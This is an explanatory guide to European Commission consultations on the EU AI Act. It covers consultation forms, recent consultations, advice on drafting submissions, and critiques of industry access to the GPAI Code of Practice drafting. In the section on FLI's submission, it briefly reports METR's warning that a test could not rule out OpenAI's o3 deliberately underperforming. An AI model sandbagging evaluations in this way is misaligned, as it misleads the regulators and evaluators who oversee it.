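# Submitting evidence to European Commission consultations on the EU AI Act

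## How the Commission consults on the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. It places strict duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These are systems in products or uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

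The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rest. Both have to work with a text that leaves key terms open. The Commission's press release *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists some of the questions officials still had to answer: what a GPAI model is, which company counts as the provider when several have contributed to one, and which actions place a model on the market. The answers affect whether a firm that adapts another company's model has legal duties of its own.

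The Commission settles such questions in documents it writes after the law has passed, and it asks for outside comment on most of them.

### What the documents can and cannot do

Guidelines give the Commission's own reading of the Act and are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) include the usual caveat that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Still, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the high-risk guidelines as a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, and expects national authorities to follow them. Guidelines carry more weight for GPAI models because the Commission itself is the enforcer. A provider that departs from the guidelines is relying on a court to eventually side with it against the Commission.

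The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. GPAI providers can sign it to show that they meet their duties, and the European Commission said before its release that signing might reduce their paperwork and serve as a benchmark for compliance. Signing does not give providers a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU lists in its Official Journal) do that. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for GPAI models.

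Implementing acts are binding Commission regulations that fill in the details of a law. A committee of member states votes on them before the Commission adopts them. Article 101 of the AI Act, for instance, requires an implementing act on the procedure for cases that may end in a fine for a GPAI provider.

### The forms of consultation

The European Commission's rules on consulting come from its Better Regulation guidelines and the accompanying *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), which contains the practical detail. Outsiders cannot enforce these rules, because the Commission describes the guidelines as internal instructions for its staff that create no legal commitments towards anyone else.

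A call for evidence comes first, before any proposal exists. The Commission posts three or four pages on Have Your Say, its public web portal, describing a problem and what it might do about it. Anyone may comment for four weeks, and the comments appear on the site immediately.

A public consultation adds a questionnaire of at most ten pages, which anyone can answer through Have Your Say for twelve weeks. By default, it runs over the same twelve weeks as the call for evidence. The Commission must hold a public consultation when it prepares an impact assessment, a formal study of a planned measure's likely effects. However, if the subject is very technical and of little interest to the general public, officials may skip the public consultation and consult specialists instead.

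That alternative is the targeted consultation, the form that someone interested in the AI Act will encounter most often. The toolbox sets no standard length for it. In principle, officials aim it at well-defined groups, and in the restricted version only people they invite may answer. The department in charge runs the consultation and announces it on its own web pages, usually with a form on EUSurvey, the Commission's questionnaire site.

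In consultations on the AI Act, the label "targeted" has done little to limit who may reply. The European Commission invited "all interested stakeholders" to answer its targeted consultation on GPAI models, and named civil society and academia alongside the companies. It also calls its 2026 consultation on high-risk systems targeted on the page for its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but public in *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its AI Act help site. Targeted consultations have, however, often given people only four to six weeks to reply, instead of the twelve they would have had under a public consultation.

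The Commission posts a draft implementing act on Have Your Say for four weeks of feedback before the committee votes. Officials must do this even if they have already held a targeted consultation or the subject is technical. The Commission allows exceptions for emergencies and for acts that leave it no real choice, but tells staff to read these exceptions narrowly. After the feedback period, the responsible department explains to the committee how it took the comments into account, and the explanation goes into a public meeting record. This rule covers the act on the procedure for GPAI fines but not guidelines, so it gives outsiders no right to see draft guidelines.

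Anyone may also comment on a proposal for a new law for eight weeks after the Commission adopts it. Officials then send a summary of the comments to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments.

The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a policy paper of 28 April, commits the Commission to consulting the public only once on each initiative where possible, through either a call for evidence or a questionnaire. The Commission may also shorten the twelve-week consultation period by up to six weeks when it consults in other ways on the same initiative. Urgent proposals should still get a call for evidence, but the responsible commissioner can waive this in extreme cases. The Commission also promised to avoid counting the main holiday periods as consultation time and to notify respondents automatically when a summary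 of the replies appears. The changes took effect immediately, with gradual implementation until the Commission revises the guidelines and toolbox.

### What officials do with the replies

European Commission staff must consider the responses they receive but don't have to answer individuals, so respondents should not expect a reply. The Commission does owe them two reports. Within eight weeks of the end of a public consultation, officials must publish a neutral factual summary of up to five pages, covering who answered, from where, and what they said. For other kinds of consultation, including the many targeted ones on the AI Act, such a summary is only good practice under the toolbox.

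The second document, the synopsis report, comes when the Commission adopts the measure. It runs to ten or fifteen pages and should cover every consultation on the initiative, including targeted ones. Officials must use it to explain how they used the input and, where relevant, why they did not take up views that many respondents shared. This is the closest the rules come to a duty to give reasons, but the report comes too late for anyone to contest them.

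The Commission publishes the replies online. Respondents must identify themselves to the Commission but can ask it to publish their answers without their names, though it publishes attached papers exactly as received. It generally puts organisations that have not joined the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists, in a separate category.

People choose for themselves whether to answer a consultation, and the European Commission warns staff against treating respondents as a sample of the EU population or weighting their answers to resemble one. The purpose is not to count how many people hold each view. The Commission wants results broken down by type of respondent, with citizens counted separately. For free-text answers, the simplest method in the toolbox is to read quickly through one group's replies to a question and note the two or three most common points. This method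 could easily miss an unusual argument.

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats ten or more responses with the same answers to all the multiple-choice questions as a campaign. Officials analyse these replies separately and report how many people took part and what they wanted, so thousands of identical replies may get only a paragraph in the report. In a consultation on sustainable corporate governance, only 855 of the 472,066 responses counted as non-campaign replies, according to *Campaigns and Consultations*, from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA).

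### The main consultations since 2024

| Subject | Opened | Closed | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice for GPAI models | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | Open questionnaire | Code published July 2025 |
| AI system definition; prohibited practices | 13 November 2024 | 11 December 2024 | Targeted | Two sets of guidelines, February 2025 |
| GPAI guidelines | 22 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Targeted | Guidelines, July 2025 |
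| High-risk classification, first round | 6 June 2025 | 18 July 2025 | Targeted | Draft guidelines, 19 May 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 4 September 2025 | 9 October 2025 | Targeted | Final guidelines, 20 July 2026 |
| Digital omnibus | 16 September 2025 | 14 October 2025 | Call for evidence | Proposal, November 2025; Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| High-risk classification, second round | 19 May 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Targeted, on a draft | Final guidelines due |
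| Template for fundamental rights impact assessments | 16 November 2026 | 15 January 2027 | Feedback on a draft | Open |

The digital omnibus is a package to simplify EU digital laws. Its AI part, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act's transparency duties include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

The Commission tends to publish its AI Act guidelines shortly before the rules they explain take effect, or even after. It published its guidelines on prohibited practices two days after the first bans took effect in February 2025, and its GPAI guidelines about two weeks before the GPAI duties began. It published the transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, for duties that started on 2 August (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, Aquí Europa). Companies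 have had little time to adjust, and anyone unhappy with a final text has had almost no time to get it changed before the rules applied.

### High-risk classification, in two rounds

The high-risk guidelines have taken longer than any others. They explain Article 6 of the Act, which the European Commission says sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The system may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already falls under EU product safety law and needs a check by an outside body, or it may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and access to credit. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, six months before the high-risk duties were to begin.

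The first round ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The Commission asked open questions, without a draft to comment on, to gather practical examples and identify points that needed clarifying. Respondents could therefore raise problems that officials had not thought of, but could not know what officials were inclined to write.

The Commission missed its February deadline for the high-risk AI guidelines. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that a revised timeline would let officials take in as much stakeholder feedback as possible, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. That may be true, but it doesn't explain much on its own, since the first consultation round had closed more than six months before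 the deadline.

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 in separate files for the general principles, the product route and the Annex III uses, so that people could read and comment on only the part that concerned them. The Commission wrote that it had taken account of the first round and of input from member states through the AI Board, where their representatives meet. It would consult the Board again and seek further comment before adopting the draft.

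In this second round, respondents had a draft and could now identify the specific paragraphs or worked examples they thought were wrong. The law firm Osborne Clarke's client note, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warned that the draft's broad reading of the product route might cover more systems than businesses had assumed.

Comments on the draft guidelines were first due on 23 June, five weeks after publication. The Commission later extended the deadline to 23 July, for a total of nine weeks. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported the closure the next day. Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties would have begun ten days after the consultation closed, with the guidelines still in draft. The omnibus avoided this by postponing the duties to 2 December 2027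 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission does not seem to have published the final guidelines as of early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Commission's recent work on the Act on 24 November and did not mention a final version. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has said it will adopt the guidelines by the end of the year. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for that date, and the Commission has already missed one deadline for the guidelines.

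### Open now

One consultation, open until 15 January 2027, concerns the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain organisations must carry out before they use a high-risk system from Annex III. This duty starts on 2 December 2027. The AI Office has published a draft questionnaire for these organisations to fill in and an explanatory note on who has to do the assessment and when (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 16 November 2026). It drew up the template with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

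Anyone can comment on the template through EUSurvey. A parallel call, for organisations willing to try the template on one of their own systems, closed on 4 December. The comment period is sixty days, about twice as long as for the GPAI guidelines, though it includes Christmas and New Year. Once the template is final, organisations under the duty will have to use it and notify the results to their market surveillance authority. Many of them will probably ask only the questions that the AI Office includes.

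## The case for answering, and how to write a useful answer

*The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, an April 2025 post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked readers to answer the Commission's consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Anyone with relevant expertise could reply, whether or not they were EU citizens. The AI Office was asking technical questions, such as how to estimate the computing power used to train a model. The writer wanted the Office to hear more from people who work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside them).

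The writer feared that without them, vague duties would "crystallize into compliance practices that are performative". Companies would attend to copyright and their reputations, and neglect the danger of losing control of advanced systems. The writer also thought the stakes were high, believing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shown willingness to sign the Code of Practice and that the EU's rules would therefore become the working standard for the leading labs and perhaps a reference for other countries.

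The Center for AI and Digital Policy Europe (CAIDP), a civil society group, bases its call for participation on fundamental rights. In *European AI Office Launches Key Initiatives for Trustworthy General Purpose AI Models* (2024), it "urges" civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and concerned citizens to take part in both the consultation on the Code and the drafting. CAIDP has also submitted its own answers, including one asking the Commission to treat dark patterns (interface designs that trick users) as a manipulative technique under the Act's bans.

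The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, informs people about consultations through its newsletter. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) gave the subject and closing date of the second high-risk round, and Uuk described the draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments in November. Neither notice included an appeal to readers to respond. FLI also writes its own submissions and lists several on its page *EU AI Act*, including feedback on the Commission's original white paper.

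### Objections from sympathetic readers

A commenter from a safety organisation disputed that AI safety was under-represented in the EU, and thought the opposite would be easier to argue. Many safety organisations had supported the Code, and respected governance researchers held almost all the chair and vice-chair positions in the drafting. The commenter still thought giving feedback was good. The writer conceded the point about representation and softened the post to say they personally believed more feedback from alignment and interpretability researchers was needed.

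They still disagreed about the Code's third draft. The writer complained that it treated misalignment as something companies might consider and left out interpretability. The commenter replied that the draft did cover loss of control, that the Code was meant to set outcomes, and that interpretability techniques were not yet good enough to make compulsory. A general plea to take alignment seriously would have added little, because people who already agreed with it were running the drafting. A researcher could have contributed more by explaining what a particular test fails to detect.

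Another reader doubted that EU rules would affect the leading labs, since they are based elsewhere. The reader argued that in a fast race to build advanced AI, these companies might leave the European market rather than slow down. The EU's rules would then not prevent a catastrophe if alignment proved hard, and Europeans would miss out on the benefits if it proved easy. The writer replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already the main signatories to the Code. When another commenter asked for evidence, the writer said only that the companies had expressed willingness and were still lobbying.

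Events have since weakened this objection. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to a news report that Uuk summarised in November 2026. So American labs do at least have to deal with the Commission, though it is much less clear whether they build or release models differently as a result. In an open letter covered in the same newsletter, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

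### Guidelines or Code of Practice?

The LessWrong post's summary of the Code of Practice mostly describes the guidelines instead, a mistake that could have wasted readers' time. The AI Office distinguished the two in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), explaining that the guidelines would deal mainly with who has duties under the GPAI rules, and the Code with how to meet them. Independent experts were drafting the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, after a separate consultation that the Commission had announced in *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

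The writer suggested five topics for comment. At least two belonged to the Code: which evaluations or interpretability audits should count as reducing systemic risk, and how the Code could include stronger safety standards. Officials working on the guidelines could have done little with an answer on either. A much better topic was whether training compute is a good enough stand-in for a model's generality, because the guidelines were going to set a threshold. Before writing, respondents should check which document is open for comment and which questions it will settle.

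### How much work it takes

Answering is appealing partly because it seems to take little effort. The think tank CEPS analysed one of the questionnaires for the Commission in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025). The questionnaire had 88 questions, the first 21 about the respondent and the other 67 about the definition of an AI system and the prohibited practices. People had four weeks to reply.

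An EU citizen working in machine learning told the LessWrong writer that answering the GPAI consultation seemed worthwhile but looked lengthy, so they had put it in a backlog. This reader also hoped that a "vote" from an EU citizen might count for a little more, though the Commission does not treat replies as votes. The writer agreed that answering would probably take a long time, and advised respondents to be thorough and to read the safety section of the draft Code as well.

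Joint answers need more people and an earlier start. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software, prepares them through a group called ORC. The Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) opened on 8 May and closed on 3 June. On 20 May, in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*, O'Riordan (2026) gave members four days to comment. A combined draft was due two days later, and a final text for internal approval two days after that. There was no time for a dedicated call, and O'Riordan warned that too little input or complete disagreement could prevent the group from submitting. For the high-risk guidelines, *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act high-risk AI guidelines* set a first deadline of 9 July and a planned submission date of 21 July, two days before the consultation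 closed.

Someone who already knows a subject and comments on one or two paragraphs can probably answer in an evening, most of it spent reading the draft. An organisation that wants to cover a whole document and get its members to agree should expect to spend weeks on it.

### Choosing what to answer

Respondents should first find out what the document under consultation can legally do. In the European Commission's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024), officials said the Act had already set out the legal concepts and asked for practical examples. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) nevertheless asked them to presume that all algorithmic and predictive systems fall under the Act unless proven otherwise. It had a serious reason, since developers can convert a neural network into an equivalent set of rules and perhaps escape regulation. However, under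 recital 12 of the Act, the definition of an AI system should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people, so officials could hardly have adopted ECNL's presumption in guidelines, even if they agreed with it.

The Commission does sometimes invite proposals to change the law. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), on high-risk systems, included a separate part for input to the annual review of the prohibited practices and of the high-risk uses in Annex III. That part was the place to argue that the Act itself omits a dangerous use.

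It also helps to answer the reasons officials have already given. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training took more than 10^22 operations. The Commission conceded that compute was an imperfect proxy, but considered benchmarks too immature and wanted a test that companies could easily check. A useful objection therefore had to offer a reliable alternative that was easy to apply, rather than repeat that compute is imperfect.

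The respondent category matters because officials sort replies by it. The 2024 form offered eight categories, including academia, civil society organisation, provider of an AI system and citizen. If a university researcher ticks "citizen", officials may read their technical comment alongside general opinions from the public. Respondents also state whether they are answering for an organisation or in a personal capacity, and employees should not answer for an organisation without permission.

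Respondents don't have to answer every question, and the Commission says so on its forms. In its submission on high-risk systems, the civil liberties group Liberties (2025) listed only the questions it had chosen to answer. The Code of Practice questionnaire, reproduced in COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act*, also accepted partial replies and let respondents upload one supporting document.

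The 2026 form limited many comments on a paragraph to 500 characters, or about 80 words, and suggested examples to 2,500 characters. The Commission asked for the exact section and paragraph each time. ACT, a trade association for small software developers, used this format well in one answer. It asked the Commission to keep a clarification in paragraph 31 and to confirm that the listed non-safety functions include logging and analytics. Elsewhere, it said that examples from typical supply relationships would help but didn't give one.

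Good borderline cases are scarce. When the Commission asked in 2024 whether respondents knew of concrete systems that met every element of the ban on harmful manipulation, only 26.4% said yes, according to CEPS, and 38.9% left the question blank. The Dutch interior ministry raised two useful cases in its answer to the same questionnaire. It asked whether a system counts as AI if experts set its weights by judgement, and what happens when an organisation uses AI to calculate weights and then puts them into a simpler program. Officials can turn questions like these into worked examples, and ideally the respondent includes their own answer and reasons.

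### FLI's submission as a model

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) is FLI's comment on the draft act about how the Commission may test GPAI models and fine their providers. It is dated 10 April 2026, about four weeks after the draft.

FLI's submission begins with five provisions it wanted the Commission to keep. One gives the Commission access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Another lets the Commission require providers to switch off logging that could track its tests. To support the first, FLI cited METR, an evaluation group, which had warned that its test of OpenAI's o3 could not rule out deliberate underperformance by the model. It is worth saying which provisions should stay, because companies have obvious reasons to oppose such access, and if only they comment on it, officials will have no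 supporting comments to weigh against their objections.

Seven recommendations follow:

| Subject | Problem in the draft, according to FLI | FLI's proposal | Precedent or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of evaluators | Narrow criteria; no duty to declare interests | Public declarations covering three years; a 12-month bar on joining a provider afterwards | EU medicines and food safety agencies |
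| Interim measures | Limited to the period before proceedings; unclear for models already on the market | Allow them at any stage and for models in use | Precautionary principle |
| Complainants | No explicit protection of their identity | Confidentiality by default | Existing protection of business secrets |
| Periodic penalty payments | No grounds, procedure or maximum | Fill the gap in the act | Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act |
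| Openness | No duty to publish results | Redacted summaries; a way for outsiders to submit evidence | EU competition law |
| Length of evaluations | Entirely at the Commission's discretion | More time for complex or risky models | Experience of outside evaluators |
| Depth of access | Unclear for models without their safeguards | Access with and without safeguards | Industry testing practice |

FLI's recommendation on independence is the most fully worked out. FLI accepted that AI has few qualified evaluators and that many of them work in industry, so it proposed lighter rules on past ties until August 2028. It also drafted two provisions on removing experts who turn out to have a conflict of interest. Some others are weaker, such as the recommendation on the length of evaluations, which gives no minimum number of days. FLI's two precedents for penalty payments are laws passed by the Parliament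 and the Council, so they do not show that the Commission can use an implementing act to fill the gap.

An individual could follow the same method for a single point. Suppose someone's first attempt reads: "Experts who evaluate AI models must be truly independent of industry." No official would disagree, and none could do anything with it. Using the facts in FLI's submission, a better version might read:

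> Article 3(1) should keep its check on contracts and shared ownership over the past 12 months, but it should also cover other ties. A researcher whose laboratory depends on free computing time from a model provider might pass the current check. Article 10 of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 already requires members of the AI Act's scientific panel to declare their interests. The Commission should add this text: "Appointed experts shall declare all funding and computing access from, and advisory roles with, providers of general-purpose AI models over the preceding three years. The Commission shall publish the declarations."

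The official now has a place in the text, an example of the problem, a rule the Commission has already accepted elsewhere, and a sentence to insert.

### Confidentiality and joint answers

Because the Commission publishes replies, respondents have to leave out confidential information. People whose best examples come from their jobs can often still describe the kind of system, its use and the legal uncertainty without naming the company or giving details that would identify it. Those who ask for anonymity should also keep personal details out of the text.

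A joint answer suits people who have a good example but no time to answer the rest of a consultation. The Commission welcomes joint answers, and 18.36% of the replies that CEPS analysed were collective. The Dutch ministry answered for the whole central government and for associations of municipalities, provinces and water authorities. But members have to agree on the text, so an unusual point may be left out. O'Riordan suggested that the discussion could still help members with their own submissions. A member whose point is left out can send it separately, in their own words, since officials may treat identical replies as a campaign.

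## The case that industry dominates and decisions are made elsewhere

A precise comment can still fail if officials hear mostly from companies, or if politicians have decided before the consultation opens. Campaign groups in Brussels argue that both happen. They point to who answers the consultations, to the private access AI companies had while experts drafted the Code of Practice, and to the digital omnibus, on which the Commission asked for comments after announcing the direction of the change.

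### Who answers

The best figures come from the 2024 consultation on the definition of an AI system and the prohibited practices, which drew about 380 replies. CEPS sorted them by the category each respondent had chosen:

| Category | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Industry organisation | 20.9% |
| Provider of an AI system | 15.1% |
| Civil society organisation | 14.1% |
| Others | 13.3% |
| Deployer of an AI system | 11.2% |
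| Academia | 10.7% |
| Public authority | 8.1% |
| Citizen | 5.7% |

Industry bodies, providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) sent 47.2% of the replies, more than three times the share from civil society. CEPS called the sample skewed and warned that it might not represent the people AI systems affect most. Belgium accounted for 58 replies, more than France, probably because so many lobby groups have offices in Brussels, while no replies came from five member states.

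Still, industry's 47.2% was the largest block but not a majority, and its members don't all want the same thing. A bank that buys software to score loan applicants may well want the Act's duties to fall on the company that built it, while that company may want them to fall on the bank. But another 13.3% of respondents picked "others". If even a quarter of them were law firms or consultancies with corporate clients, industry and its advisers made up more than half of respondents.

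Officials are supposed to read each group's answers separately, so a group's share of replies doesn't measure its influence. The imbalance in replies probably matters more for what officials learn. If most of the practical examples come from companies, officials will know a lot about where the rules are awkward to follow and much less about the people AI systems have harmed.

Industry's share was higher still in the Commission's digital fitness check, a review of how well EU digital laws work together. It received slightly under 200 submissions in almost four months, and more than 60% came from industry, according to Pliauškaitė (2026), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The call for evidence on the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, received over 4,000, so turnout depends heavily on the subject. With fewer than 200 replies, twenty more from researchers would visibly change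 the breakdown, which is a reason to take part.

### Private access to the Code of Practice

Companies don't depend on questionnaires, and this is the stronger part of the critics' case. The AI Office's 2024 consultation on the Code drew about 430 submissions. The thirteen experts who wrote the drafts then took comments from about 1,000 participants, in meetings and in writing.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, drew on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. The two groups found that the companies whose models the Code would cover had their own workshops with the experts chairing the drafting. The reported invitation list had fifteen US companies on it, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

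About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources told the investigators that the promised minutes never reached them. In the general meetings, participants could not unmute themselves. They typed questions into an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, and a participant from the rights group Article 19 recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

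The investigation also compared drafts with lobbying papers. Google and Microsoft had both argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks companies must assess to the list they may consider, and the third draft made that change. It also softened a duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems, requiring companies instead to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them.

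This is good evidence that the companies got things they wanted, but weaker evidence of how they got them. The experts had comments from hundreds of organisations to consider, and the papers show what Google and Microsoft asked for but not why the experts agreed. Corporate Europe Observatory also concentrated on requests that succeeded, while a fair test would also count those that failed.

Reports of unequal access continued after April. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he is not an obvious opponent of the institution. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group of members of the European Parliament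 who had worked on the Act then complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Parliament had no say on significant late changes. The members objected in particular to the removal of provisions on public transparency.

#### The defence

The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with workshops held only for providers.

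Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered the investigators a better defence. He said the process could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office gave providers direct access but also brought in civil society, which the AI Act did not require. The AI Office also had a practical reason to talk to providers separately, since a voluntary code would have achieved little if the main companies had refused to sign.

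But the same fact gave the companies leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU judged the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let providers weaken it by threatening not to sign. They thought the Commission was underestimating the strength of its position, since it could formally adopt the Code without those signatures and companies would have to comply with the Act anyway.

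Industry thought it had lost. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by headcount. When the final Code appeared in July, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, said it was overly prescriptive, went beyond the Act, and had worse provisions on copyright complaints than before. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said providers had won important concessions, but he and his colleagues had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text.

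Complaints from both sides do not show that the Code struck the right balance. Companies object to most rules they expect to have to follow, and then usually comply. Google said the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe but committed to signing it anyway, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Meta's refusal to sign is weaker evidence that the Code was demanding than it seems, because Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the company had announced it in February, five months before there was a final text.

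Overall, the critics have shown that access was unequal. They have not shown that providers controlled the result.

#### The consultants

The AI Office paid the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, along with CEPS, to help run the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 and that Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, each paying €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

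According to the investigators' sources, the contractors organised meetings and also reviewed or summarised written comments from stakeholders, so anyone who sent a comment had reason to care who they were. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a problem from a democratic point of view. CEPS's work on the 2024 questionnaire is somewhat reassuring, because it told the Commission plainly that industry had too large a share of the replies, a finding its corporate members are unlikely to have wanted.

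In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Their complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision. The three ongoing AI inquiries she described in 2026, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, did not include one into the consultants.

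Corporate Europe Observatory had more success with a complaint about technical standards. The complaint led the Ombudsman to open an inquiry in September 2025 into how the Commission ensures that AI standard-setting is open and inclusive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025).

Another of the three inquiries began with a member of the European Parliament, who noticed that the Code seems to excuse providers, in some circumstances, from recording energy use that the Act requires them to record. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole, not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If that is right, anyone who objected to a clause had to say so during the drafting, when providers had better access to the process.

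### The digital omnibus

The Commission ran its call for evidence on the digital omnibus from 16 September to 14 October 2025. Its announcement, *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), tied the call to a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. Officials asked how to simplify the rules, so people who wanted to keep them unchanged could say so only by rejecting the premise of the question.

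Meta (2025) went far beyond simplification, asking the EU to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act, delete the rules on general-purpose models and loosen those on high-risk systems. Its main argument was that risk comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses instead of models. Meta also objected to the threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk, arguing that companies cannot measure training compute precisely and that some newer models perform well with much less.

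EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, asked for roughly the opposite in its *Consultation response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* (2025). It urged the Commission to leave the safeguards alone and focus on enforcement. It called the process "exclusion by design" because the deadlines were very short and the Commission's "reality checks", meetings on how rules work in practice, had almost exclusively involved industry.

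EDRi published this on 15 October, the day after the call closed, and already expected the proposal around 19 November. The Commission kept to that date, which left it 36 days to read the replies and finish its proposals on data, cybersecurity and AI. Pliauškaitė notes that the Commission has given itself about a year for the fitness check.

#### Who got what

The proposal set the same later dates for the high-risk duties as the final law, but it would have let the Commission apply the duties earlier once it judged that standards and other support were ready. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association that had published its own simplification demands in June 2025, backed the delay but wanted fixed dates. Its February paper, *AI omnibus* (2026), also asked for a separate law on the delay, so that the Parliament and the Council could take their time over the rest. DIGITALEUROPE wanted machinery,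 radio equipment and other regulated products to follow AI rules written into their own safety laws.

The Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in the summer of 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the new high-risk timeline as fixed. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* covers the treatment of machinery and other products. Set against the requests, the result looks like this:

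| Request | From | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | No, but a 16-month delay for Annex III systems |
| Delete the GPAI rules | Meta | No |
| Fixed later dates for high-risk duties | DIGITALEUROPE | Yes |
| A separate law for the delay | DIGITALEUROPE | No |
| Machinery under its own safety law | DIGITALEUROPE | Yes |
| The same for all other regulated products | DIGITALEUROPE | In part: the Commission may limit overlapping duties |
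| No reopening of the Act's safeguards | EDRi | No |

Industry did well, though its most ambitious request failed. The final law also banned certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law expanded the AI Office's enforcement role as well. Industry would presumably have left out that expansion if it had simply dictated the text.

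It is much harder to show that the call for evidence affected the result. The delay had a practical justification that was clear without a consultation. The technical standards were late, and several member states had not yet set up their enforcement authorities. The delay also had powerful supporters. The chief executives of leading European companies called for a two-year pause in July 2025, and Meta could cite the governments of Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia as wanting simpler AI rules.

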